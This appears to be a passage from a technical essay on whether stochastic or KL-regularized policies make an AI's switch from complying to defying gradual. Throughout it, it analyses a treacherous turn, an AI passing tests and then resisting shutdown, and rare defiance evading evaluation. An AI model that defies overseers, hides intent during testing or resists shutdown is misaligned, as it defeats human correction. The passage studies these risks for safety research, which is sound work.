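# Whether stochastic, bounded and heuristic policies smooth out abrupt shifts in optimal behavior

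## Policies, randomness and what counts as an abrupt shift

Decision theory and reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and reward) both start from the question of which action is best in a given situation. A small increase in an agent's abilities, or a small change in the value of an outcome, can suddenly make an option that was never worth taking the best one available. An agent that always takes the best option then changes its behavior completely. This matters for AI safety because developers test today's systems to predict how stronger ones will behave. If behavior changes abruptly at some level of capability, tests below that level may not reveal this. But real agents, such as people and trained neural networks, choose with some randomness, compute imperfectly and act on learned habits, so their behavior may change gradually even where the best action changes abruptly.

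### An agent that can comply or defy

Suppose an agent can comply with an instruction or defy it. Complying is worth 50 points. Defying is worth 100 points if it succeeds, which has probability c, and nothing if it fails, so its expected value is 100c. The value gap, written Δ, is the value of one action minus the value of its rival, here 100c − 50. Complying is better by one point at c = 0.49, and defying is better by one point at c = 0.51.

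A maximizer switches abruptly from one action to the other at c = 0.5 because its choice depends only on which action has the higher value, not on the size of the gap. Both values change smoothly through that point.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved the general result for reinforcement learning. If every reward changes by at most ε, every optimal value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor (the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay). No such bound holds for the best action. Wherever two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best action. Breaking ties at random does not remove the jump, because an agent that tosses a coin at exactly c = 0.5 still switches from never defying to always defying as c crosses that point.

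An older argument in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) reaches a similar conclusion by widening the set of options. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, calls it "more options, more problems" and gives the example of an AI built to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing its work well. Later it can also administer heroin, and later still it can fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Each new option yields more smiles than good work does, and the AI's goal stays the same throughout. In the entry's notation, U is what the AI maximizes and V is what people value, with V set to 0 for never running the AI. Maximizing U over the narrow set of options gives a policy with an expected V above zero, while maximizing it over the wide set gives one with an expected V below zero.

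The entry also describes a strategic variant, the treacherous turn, in which an AI understands that its programmers would stop it and behaves well until they no longer can. The comply/defy example is a simplified treacherous turn, where c is the AI's ability to get away with defying. An entirely new option can be treated the same way, as an option whose chance of success rises from zero.

The philosopher John Danaher raised an objection he considered forceful, that rigorous tests in a confined environment ought to reveal whether an AI is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, replied with an analogy to a con man. Suppose someone is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday gives no evidence of whether he is honest, since a con man would hand them over as readily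 as an honest man. The reply is sound for a con man who never slips, but one who sometimes grabbed at the five dollars would be much easier to catch. The argument, as presented on Arbital, assumes an AI coherent enough to count as maximizing a utility function. It compares one optimum with another and leaves open how an agent that only roughly follows the optimum would get from the old one to the new one.

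### The vocabulary of imperfect choice

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. "Comply if c is below 0.5, otherwise defy" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". An argmax policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, like a shopper who buys whichever brand is a cent cheaper. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). The number τ is the temperature, and it sets how random the policy is. With two actions the rule becomes

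P(defy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)).

At τ = 10 the agent defies 2% of the time when c is 0.1, 12% when c is 0.3, and 47.5% when c is 0.49. At τ = 1 it defies less than 1% of the time at c = 0.45 and 27% at c = 0.49. As τ approaches 0, the softmax policy becomes an argmax policy. As τ goes to infinity, the policy chooses evenly among all actions, which *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes as uniform exploration. The switch width, the range of capability over which the probability of the new action goes from 10% to 90%, grows in proportion to τ. Under softmax, the log-odds of defying (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions) equal Δ/τ, so they are linear in the value gap.

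Economists use the same formula in a model called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or two sounds was stronger and found the answers most erratic when the two were close in strength. Similarly, a commuter might nearly always take a route that saves half an hour, but take one that saves ten seconds only a little more than half the time. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought the idea into game theory with a model in which each player chooses this way and expects the others to do so too. In later work, the formula has a precision parameter λ, which equals 1/τ. Goeree and colleagues draw two curves, a shallow S at λ = 0.2 and a near-step at λ = 2,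 which correspond to temperatures of 5 and 0.5.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. In natural-logarithm units, a policy that always complies has entropy 0, one that complies nine times in ten has about 0.33, and one that tosses a coin has 0.69. Entropy regularization adds a reward for entropy to the training objective. Suppose c = 0.49 and each unit of entropy adds 10 points. Always complying scores 50, while tossing a coin scores 49.5 for the actions plus 6.9 for the entropy, so training favors a policy close to a coin toss. The exact optimum is the softmax policy with τ = 10. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) states that, in general, the optimal policy is random at every temperature above zero, and that at zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

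A KL penalty, weighted by β, lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the reference model defies one time in a hundred, and c is exactly 0.5 so that reward favors neither action, the best trained policy also defies one time in a hundred. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) motivates the penalty by noting that training on reward alone can ruin the fluent, varied language a model learned earlier. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus when the reference policy is uniform.

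A bounded agent, such as a chess player with ten seconds on the clock, has limited time, memory, information or computing power. A heuristic is a learned rule that uses features of the situation to choose an action without comparing the values of all options, as when a driver takes the ring road whenever it rains. An agent with the heuristic "comply whenever a supervisor is present" would not change its behavior as c passed 0.5, but might change it sharply when the supervisor left the room.

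### Three sources of randomness

Discussions of noisy agents often don't distinguish between sampling at output, randomness that training rewards, and errors in estimated value. These three have different causes, and removing one can leave the others in place.

Sampling at output is the familiar kind of randomness in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network assigns every possible next token a score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure draws a token. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), operators typically apply the temperature in this step only when the model is in use, not in training. Setting it to zero removes the deliberate randomness without altering the network. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intended randomness from "implementation randomness", which arises in the system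 that runs the model and persists at temperature zero. A language model's temperature also differs from τ, the temperature in the comply/defy formula, because τ divides the values of actions, whereas the language model's setting divides token scores, which need not be values of anything.

Training can also reward randomness, through entropy regularization or a KL penalty. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) names two standard algorithms that include such a term: PPO, which adds an entropy bonus, and SAC, which adjusts the temperature during training. The network then learns to spread probability across actions. Always picking the most likely action hides that spread but doesn't change the learned probabilities.

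Errors in estimated value can smooth behavior even when the policy itself has no randomness. For example, an agent that cannot compute c might run five mental rehearsals of defiance, each succeeding with probability c, and defy if at least three succeed. This agent applies an argmax policy to a noisy estimate. It defies 6% of the time when c is 0.2, 32% when c is 0.4 and 68% when c is 0.6, a gradual curve much like softmax. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) establishes an equivalence of this kind between quantal response and games with randomly perturbed payoffs. Goeree and colleagues add that economists more commonly attribute the noise to variables the observer cannot see, so a choice that looks random to the researcher may be a fixed response to something unmeasured.

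The effect of an error depends on whether it is redrawn each time. An agent that always overestimates c by 0.1 still jumps, but at c = 0.4. A thousand such agents, each with a different fixed error, produce a smooth average even though each one jumps. Softmax noise is also separate from estimation error. A softmax policy treats a five-point gap between estimates the same way whether they come from three trials or a thousand because, as *MaxInfoRL* points out, the rule ignores uncertainty in its estimates.

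### Random words and random plans

A language model given the comply/defy instruction twenty times may comply every time but word each reply differently ("Certainly, starting now", "I'll get on with that"), so random text doesn't imply a random plan. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) measures variation in meaning rather than wording by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. Here all twenty replies fall into one group, so the entropy over meanings is zero.

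Two findings suggest that much of the randomness in model output is of this shallow sort. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of the tokens in the top 30% by next-token entropy were used for planning; many of the rest varied only phrasing or details of a calculation. Most planning tokens did have high entropy, however, so randomness can also affect the plan. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that sampling temperature had very little effect on models' repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs.

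Randomness in a model's text is not cleanly separate from randomness in its decisions, however. On a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so sampling one token at random can amount to choosing the answer at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found low consistency when small models answered the same questions repeatedly. In longer tasks a small difference can also grow, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of software agents. For one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 at the default temperature to 56 at temperature zero, so deterministic sampling delayed the split without preventing it. In one pair of runs, a slight difference in reasoning at token 94 led to different strategies, and only one succeeded. The entropy of a model's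 text is therefore a poor measure of the entropy of its decisions, and only the entropy of its decisions bears directly on whether a switch from complying to defying is gradual.

### Four senses of "abrupt"

A shift can be abrupt as payoffs vary. To test for this, an experimenter keeps one agent fixed, raises c from 0.4 to 0.6 in small steps, and records how often the agent defies. The formulas above describe this case.

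A shift can also be abrupt across models of rising capability, where developers determine how much capability increases from one model to the next. Suppose one model has a 0.3 chance of successful defiance and its successor has a 0.7 chance. With τ = 10 in both, the rate of defiance rises from 12% to 88%. The underlying curve is smooth, but an observer who sees only these two models sees a jump. Successive models usually differ in training and temperature as well, so they may not lie on the same curve.

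A shift over training time is a change between earlier and later versions of a single model. The model's behavior might change completely within a few updates, even if the finished policy responds gradually to payoffs. It might also drift for weeks toward a finished argmax policy that jumps at c = 0.5.

Finally, a shift can have abrupt consequences even if the probability of the behavior rises only slightly. If defiance goes from one decision in a million to one in ten thousand, the change is barely visible on a chart of percentages. But a system that makes a million decisions a day goes from about one defiant act a day to about a hundred, and if a single success does irreversible harm, the damage is sudden. A shift can be smooth in one of these senses and abrupt in another, so evidence from a payoff experiment does not settle what happens between model releases.

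### The smoothing claim and two counterpoints

According to the smoothing claim, stochastic, bounded or heuristic agents change their behavior gradually even where the optimal action changes abruptly. If this is right, a new behavior should be rare before it is common, which would give developers a chance to notice it early. Xu proves that, for one kind of agent, entropy regularization limits how fast the policy can change as rewards change, though this lowers the reward the agent receives.

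One counterpoint is that the randomness may not last. Maximizing average reward without any added term leads toward deterministic policies, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) cites the observation that a language model's entropy falls quickly as its performance rises when training has no such term. Reinforcement learning may therefore remove the noise that smoothing depends on. The other counterpoint is that gradual change is not necessarily safe, because a slow rise in the frequency of a rare harmful act can be dangerous if the early cases go unrecognized or if a single case does enough damage.

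## How far softmax spreads out a single switch

Softmax replaces the jump in the comply/defy example with a slope. Whether anyone could notice the slope in practice depends on its width, which is easy to calculate.

### The switch width

Under softmax the log-odds of defying are Δ/τ, so if Δ rises by k points for each unit of capability, the log-odds rise by k/τ. When p, the probability of defying, is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are −ln 9, or about −2.2. When p is 90%, the log-odds are about +2.2. To get from one to the other, capability has to rise by

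switch width = 2 ln 9 · τ/k ≈ 4.4 τ/k.

In the comply/defy example Δ = 100c − 50, so k is 100.

| τ | Defies 10% of the time at | Defies 90% of the time at | Switch width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | c = 0.28 | c = 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 1 | c = 0.478 | c = 0.522 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | c = 0.4978 | c = 0.5022 | 0.0044 |

A developer who tested at c = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would see the rate of defiance climb steadily at τ = 10. At τ = 1, the agent would defy in 0.7% of trials at c = 0.45 and 99.3% at c = 0.55. At τ = 0.1, the switch would be abrupt for most practical purposes, with defiance in fewer than one in 20,000 trials at c = 0.49 and in almost every trial at c = 0.51.

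Some defiance occurs below the 10% mark. There, p is close to exp(Δ/τ), so each equal step in capability multiplies the probability by the same factor. At τ = 1, the factor is 2.7 for every 0.01 of c. The agent defies about once in 22,000 trials at c = 0.4 and about once in 150 at c = 0.45. A thousand trials at c = 0.4 would probably show no defiance.

### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes complying worth 500 points and successful defiance worth 1,000. The two actions still tie at c = 0.5, but k rises to 1,000. At τ = 10 the switch width falls from 0.44 to 0.044, just as it would if the temperature dropped to 1 with the original payoffs. At c = 0.45 the agent now defies 0.7% of the time instead of 38%. Higher stakes therefore make this agent choose the better action more often on either side of the tie and switch more abruptly between the two actions.

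If the prize for defiance rises tenfold while the reward for complying stays at 50, the switch also moves. The two options now tie at c = 0.05, and the agent already defies 90% of the time at c = 0.072.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes the corresponding point about training with a KL penalty. Dividing the objective by the scale of the reward shows that the best policy depends only on the ratio of the penalty to that scale, so doubling all rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty. A temperature of 10 therefore means little without knowing the units and typical size of the payoffs.

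Some random policies do not switch more sharply as the stakes rise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability during training, which leads to a policy that picks outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Applied to the expected values in the comply/defy example, that rule makes the probability of defying 100c/(100c + 50), which is 17% at c = 0.1, 50% at c = 0.5 and only 67% at c = 1. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the factor of ten cancels. The softmax switch therefore narrows at high stakes because τ is held fixed while the payoffs grow, and whether real agents hold τ fixed is an open question.

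### Starting from an existing model

Language models come to reinforcement learning with habits from their earlier training, and a KL penalty holds the new policy near those habits. Write π for the new policy, π0 for the reference policy and r(a) for the reward of action a. The objective is

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of π from π0, the average of ln(π/π0) over the new policy's own choices. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by maximizing this objective under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

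r(a) − β(ln(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1) + μ = 0,

where μ is a constant that enforces the constraint and has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) proportional to π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from the policy in this formula. That divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower.

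The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) cites the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and control theory work from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the result. When π0 is uniform, the formula is ordinary softmax with τ = β. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best policy in tasks with many steps has this form at every step, with an action's long-run value in place of its immediate reward.

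For two actions, the formula becomes

log-odds of defying = ln(prior odds) + Δ/β,

where the prior odds are the odds of defying under the reference model. A rise in capability changes only Δ, so the log-odds still climb by k/β per unit and the switch width is still 4.4 β/k. The prior moves the midpoint, which now comes where Δ equals β · ln(1/prior odds). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves an identity that makes this easier to see: a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus the average of ln π0(a). In effect, each action starts with a handicap of β · ln(1/π0(a)) points, and softmax does the rest.

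If a reference model's odds of defying are one in a million, defiance starts 13.8 points behind at β = 1. Since Δ grows by one point for every 0.01 of c, the midpoint moves from c = 0.5 to about c = 0.64. The width is still 0.044, as it was without the prior. At c = 0.6, defying is already worth ten points more than complying, but the agent defies only about 2% of the time. By c = 0.66, it defies 90% of the time. Seeing no defiance in tests at c = 0.55 would therefore be very weak evidence about how the agent behaves at c = 0.66.

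At β = 10 the handicap is 138 points, and Δ never exceeds 50. Even at c = 1, when defiance always succeeds, the agent defies with probability 0.00015, or about once in 6,700 decisions. A strong penalty combined with a low prior can therefore prevent the switch across the whole possible range. Relative to the width of the switch, though, the delay doesn't depend on β. Prior odds of one in a million delay the midpoint by about 3.1 switch widths, and each further tenfold drop in those odds adds about half a width.

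A prior probability of one in a million is not unusual for a plan. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for trajectories, which are complete sequences of actions, so π0 can be the probability of a whole plan. If a plan takes ten steps and the reference model would take each with probability one in four, the whole plan has a prior probability of about one in a million. However, the probabilities of different plans with the same reward add up. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes that optimization does not change the relative frequencies of such plans, so a thousand ways of defying, each with a prior probability of one in a billion, count together as one option with a prior probability of one in a million.

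Ordinary softmax has no prior to offset the number of options, so that number can shift the midpoint considerably. If the agent has twenty equally good ways to defy and one way to comply, the midpoint at τ = 10 is c = 0.2 instead of 0.5. The width again doesn't change.

### When the delay does not hold

Developers sometimes update the reference policy during training, so that the penalty applies to movement away from the latest model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m such rounds, each trained to its optimum, give the same result as one round against the original reference with the penalty divided by m. The earlier agent with β = 10, prior odds of one in a million and c = 1 defies 0.015% of the time after one round, 2.2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. The payoffs and the agent's ability to succeed stay the same throughout. The penalty limits movement within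 each round, but the cumulative change is abrupt over training time.

The spread also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version heavily penalizes a policy for often doing what the reference rarely does. The reversed version, which averages over the reference's choices, heavily penalizes a policy for dropping what the reference often does, but only lightly for taking up a rare act. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on the loss of varied strategies in reinforcement learning, derives the best policy under this reversed penalty. Each action's probability is β · π0(a) divided by the distance between its reward and a constant that lies above every reward. Starting from even odds, the better of two actions reaches 99% when the reward gap Δ is about 50β, compared with 4.6β under the usual penalty, so some of the old behavior persists over a much wider range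 of reward gaps.

The low prior, however, loses most of its effect. With prior odds of one in a million and β = 1 in that solution, the comply/defy agent defies 10% of the time at c = 0.511, 50% at c = 0.52 and 90% only at c = 0.60. The switch is twice as wide as under the usual penalty, but it starts much earlier. It is also steep at first, rising from about one defiance in 100,000 decisions at c = 0.509 to one in ten at c = 0.511.

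All of these figures describe the best policy under the objective, and training may not reach it. If the reference model defies once in a million attempts and training samples 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes defiance, leaving no defiant act for the reward to reinforce. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a standard identity showing that any policy scores below the optimal policy by β times its KL divergence from that policy. If the optimal policy defies one time in a thousand, a policy that never defies scores only 0.001β lower, and one that defies one time in a hundred scores about 0.014β lower. Getting a rare rate right barely improves the objective, so real rates in the tail could differ from the formula by a factor of ten in either direction.

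*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, which therefore cannot be deterministic. This is true, but the probability can be too small to matter. With even prior odds, β = 0.1 and a gap of 50 points, the losing action has a probability of about exp(−500). As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes ordinary maximization among the actions the reference allows, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes.

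In at least one setting, a KL penalty turns a jump in the outcome of training into a gradual change. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes marks wrong answers as right. Without a penalty, training drives the share of bad answers to either 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold the checker's quality falls. With any positive penalty weight β, the share settles at an intermediate value that depends on β, where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* raises doubts about relying on this, since the penalty only counteracts a pressure that the reward keeps exerting, and developers have to tune it carefully.

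### The argument over argmax and softmax

In November 2022, commenters on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, argued over whether the standard arguments for AI risk depend on argmax. The discussion started with a remark that an AI that doesn't try to approximate argmax would lose to an equally well-resourced one that does, so it would be a pity if safety required giving argmax up.

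A critic of argmax replied that no useful advanced AI will use it. Predictions quickly become less certain the further ahead they go, partly because of physics and partly because the agent has to approximate. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will then tend to pick one it has overestimated. The critic argued that handling the uncertainty correctly leads to something more like softmax, and that alignment arguments that rest on argmax are ill-founded.

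A defender of the standard arguments asked which of them would fail if an AI chose by softmax instead of argmax. Suppose a superintelligent AI with a flawed goal is ordered to shut down, and it estimates that staying on is worth vastly more than shutting down. Softmax would then pick staying on with a probability near 1, almost the same as argmax, which would always pick it.

The critic thought this example assumed failure from the start. The two were disputing whether any slight flaw in a goal ends in disaster because a powerful search magnifies it. The critic believed that distant values are so uncertain that long-range plans converge on gaining options and influence, whatever the goal, and that small flaws therefore make little difference. The defender still couldn't see why the original argument would fail with "softmax" in place of "argmax".

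The defender is right about the shutdown example for any fixed temperature. If staying on is worth 1,000 points more than shutting down, the odds of staying on are exp(100) to 1 at τ = 10 and still about 22,000 to 1 at τ = 100. The probability of staying on would fall to 62% at a temperature of 2,000.

The critic replies that uncertainty grows too. Suppose the agent's estimate of the gap contains a fresh random error each time, drawn from a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) of scale s. Choosing the action with the higher estimated value then produces exactly the softmax curve, with s in place of τ. Let the true gap grow by 50 points for each year the plan covers, while s starts at 1 and doubles every year. The agent picks the better action 99.96% of the time with a five-year plan, 62% with a ten-year plan and 51% with a fifteen-year plan.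 In this case the critic is right, and large distant stakes hardly affect the choice. But if the gap also doubles every year, as it might for an AI whose resources compound, the ratio of the gap to s never falls and the agent stays decisive. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast the gap and the uncertainty grow, and neither commenter estimated these rates.

An agent can be very unsure of a value and still choose deterministically. If it believes that defying is worth anywhere from 10,000 points less to 10,100 points more than complying, with every value in between equally likely, then defying is worth 50 points more on average, and an agent that maximizes expected value defies every time. Uncertainty makes behavior gradual only if the agent's estimates vary from one decision to the next, or if it has some reason to randomize.

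Gavin and Jan give reasons of the second kind in *we can do better than argmax*, which discusses how people should choose charitable projects to support. They recommend dividing resources among several options according to confidence, rather than putting everything on the favorite, when a whole community is working together or when some opportunities are fleeting or not yet known. These are good reasons for spreading a budget, but they apply much less to a single agent facing one irreversible choice, such as whether to shut down, because the agent can't divide itself between the options.

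### Does softmax select for noise?

The critic's complaint that argmax selects for noise is correct. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest estimate will be overestimated by about 32 points on average. Under a softmax policy, the average overestimate of the chosen plan is nearly as large at τ = 1, but falls to about 10 points at τ = 10 and about 1 point at τ = 100. A high temperature therefore reduces the problem, but it also makes the agent choose worse plans more often when the plans differ in true value.

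Softmax works less well against a few very large errors. Suppose the agent overestimates one of a million plans by 1,000 points, perhaps because the plan exploits a loophole in the scoring. At τ = 10, this plan has exp(100) times the weight of an ordinary one, far more than the other 999,999 combined. The argument about magnified flaws was mainly about plans like this, so the defender can replace argmax with softmax and the argument still holds unless τ is very high.

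Another participant suggested that people instead plan by generating plausible plans and then shifting toward the ones likely to succeed. A reply wrote this as the KL formula, with the generator as π0, and concluded that it was much like maximizing value minus a penalty for departing from the usual. Someone else objected that if every possible 600-token essay praising a company were scored by how positive it is, minus a penalty for being improbable, the winner might be the word "good" repeated 600 times. The answer was that the KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of essays and can't be written as a penalty on each essay separately. Each sensible essay is improbable, but there are so many of them that a policy that samples can produce one nearly every time, even if a search for the single highest score would not.

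A generator of plausible plans therefore does protect the agent, but the protection grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against a plan. At β = 10, a plan with prior odds of one in a billion becomes as likely to be chosen as the sensible alternatives once the agent overestimates its value by 207 points. Whether 207 points is a large margin depends on how wrong the agent's estimates can get.

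### Do small errors in the goal wash out?

In a single softmax choice with temperature τ, a flaw in the goal that changes the value gap by 2 points changes the log-odds by 2/τ. At τ = 10, this moves an evenly balanced choice from 50% to 55%. At τ = 0.1, the same flaw makes one option almost certain. A flaw has little effect when it is small compared with τ, but its effect grows if the flaw grows with the stakes while τ stays fixed.

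The critic's claim about convergence is a separate argument. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) sets it out at length. Empowerment is, roughly, how much influence an agent's possible actions have over the future. Cannell argues that as plans get longer, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals begin the same way, by gaining knowledge, resources and influence. He concludes that an AI built to increase human empowerment would serve humans' long-term interests without a detailed model of their values.

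If that is right, an intended goal and a slightly flawed one recommend much the same next action. But both also favor staying switched on, since, as Cannell notes, an agent about to die has almost no empowerment. For an AI that pursues goals of its own, convergence shrinks the difference between goals but leaves a large gap between staying on and shutting down under nearly all of them, as in the defender's example. Cannell accepts that convergence is bad in one respect, because a selfish AI and an altruistic one would look alike at first and diverge only later. In the comply/defy example, that later divergence would itself be a switch, so convergence may postpone the effects of a flawed goal without removing them.

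The convergence may also fail for agents that only approximate empowerment, as all real agents must. Cannell describes a simulation by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep another agent's options open in a simple grid world. With a long planning horizon, the assistant got out of the way and let the other agent reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short horizon, it blocked the tunnel, apparently to keep the other agent out of a place with few options. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* argues more generally that approximations tend to diverge from what they approximate in new environments. Cannell answers that bad approximations would handicap selfish AIs just as much. That may be true, but the errors could still be large.

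### Whose stakes?

In the KL formula, r is the reward assigned in training, which can be quite different from what is really at stake. Both sides of the LessWrong exchange assumed that an AI's action probabilities depend on the real stakes. But a typical coding task might give a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, whether the program sorts photographs or runs a power station. The rewards for two actions then differ by at most 1. At β = 0.1 and even prior odds, the log-odds can't exceed 10, however much the outcome matters.

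Suppose a model trained this way later handles two bank transfers, one of ten dollars and one of ten million. The formula gives no reason to expect a switch a million times narrower for the larger transfer. That would require either training rewards that grew with the sums involved or a model that had learned to weigh the sums itself. Without either, the switch would be equally wide in both cases, and the defender could not infer from the size of the prize that the model would almost certainly defy. The model might still defy at a high rate for other reasons, such as a habit that training had reinforced on small tasks. A model that had learned from human writing that large sums deserve more care might behave differently again. Algebra cannot distinguish these cases, so one has to vary the payoffs and record what the model chooses.

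## What theory says about long sequences, limited attention and interacting agents

The softmax formulas so far describe one agent making one choice with an immediate payoff. A language model writing a proof makes thousands of choices, one per token, and may get a single reward at the end. In long sequences, a small change in reward can add up over many steps before it affects the choice between two actions.

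### From rewards to policies

Xu treats text generation as a decision problem in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. If rewards change by at most ε, any optimal value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is the sum of ε from the current step, γε from the next, γ²ε from the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, optimal values can change by up to 100 times as much as rewards.

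An action that leads every alternative by g points in value remains the best if every reward changes by less than g(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. The bound is divided by 2 because the best action's value can fall while another's rises. At γ = 0.99, a one-point lead is enough if every reward changes by less than 0.005.

A tie has no such margin. Xu proves this by adding a tiny amount to the value of one tied action, then working backward to find the rewards that would produce the new values. These differ from the original rewards by at most 1 + γ times the amount added, so the change in reward can be as small as one likes. A policy that had split its choices evenly among m tied actions now always chooses the one whose value was raised, which moves (m − 1)/m of its probability at once, or 95% with twenty tied actions.

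A tiny change in reward can make the policy jump only to an action that already earned about as much reward as the old one. The two actions can still differ in ways the reward doesn't measure. If training rewards only the final answer, an honest derivation and a lucky guess with an invented justification score the same. Xu argues that such ties are common in language models, and that small extra terms in the reward then determine which of these very different behaviors is optimal. One length-control method that Xu discusses gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses the requested length. If one correct answer is 100 tokens closer to that length than another, a maximizer would always write the closer one, even though it scores only 0.03 points higher.

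Entropy regularization removes the jump. The best policy is then a softmax over long-run values, which now include the entropy bonuses the agent will earn later. Xu shows that these values also change by at most ε/(1 − γ), and that softmax turns a limited change in values into a limited change in probabilities. The result is

total variation distance ≤ ε / (2τ(1 − γ)).

The total variation distance between two policies is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. With two actions, it is the change in the probability of either one. For a single choice, γ is 0 and the bound is almost exact near a tie. If τ = 10 and complying and defying have equal value, adding one point to the value of defying and subtracting one from the value of complying raises the probability of defying from 50% to about 55%, a change almost equal to the bound of 0.05.

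Over long sequences the bound can become useless. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 5,000 times the reward change, so a change of 0.001 gives a bound of 5, although the distance can never exceed 1. The bound guarantees that at most a tenth of the probability moves only if no reward changes by more than 0.00002.

The bound is a worst case, and actual changes can be much smaller, but some choices come close to it. Suppose an agent commits permanently to one of two ways of working that give the same reward at every step. If the reward for one of them rises by 0.001 per step, its value rises by 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and at τ = 0.01 the probability of choosing it goes from 50% to 99.995%. If the agent could instead choose again at every step, with no effect on later steps, the same change would raise the probability to only 52.5%. Softmax choices can therefore shift nearly as abruptly as argmax choices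 when an early choice commits the agent for many steps.

### What the guarantee assumes

Xu's theorem compares exact optima at a fixed temperature τ, with the same options before and after the change. If τ falls during training, the policy can change sharply with no change in reward. A new option can also cause a jump. For example, an agent at τ = 10 might at first only be able to comply, which earns 50 points. If it then gains access to a tool worth 100 points, it will use the tool 99.3% of the time from the start.

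The theorem also varies rewards rather than abilities. In the comply/defy example this makes no difference, since a higher chance of success simply raises the expected reward. In longer tasks, small gains in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose defying takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and earns 100 points if they do. The whole plan works 13% of the time when each step is 98% reliable, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. With τ = 10 and 50 points for complying, the agent goes from defying 10% of the time to 90% as the reliability of each step rises from 98.7% to 99.7%. The switch is as wide as before in terms of the plan's overall chance of success, but a developer who tracked the reliability of single steps would see most of the change within one percentage point.

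When several reward models score different kinds of prompts, Xu assumes that the model combines these reward models using weights that don't depend on the rewards, and notes that the proof would not hold if they did.

The requirement of an exact optimum is the hardest to meet in practice, because training algorithms stop short of it. Xu experimented on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large shifts on safety and human-values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify. But each comparison is between one trained model and another, and Xu points out that noise in training makes results vary from run to run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training outcomes are sensitive to small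 changes, but much weaker evidence that the optimal policy jumped.

### Smoother training is not smoother behavior

Randomness also smooths the training objective, which is the average reward as a function of the network's parameters. Most reinforcement learning improves a policy by following this function's slope uphill, which is difficult if the function is too jagged to have a slope.

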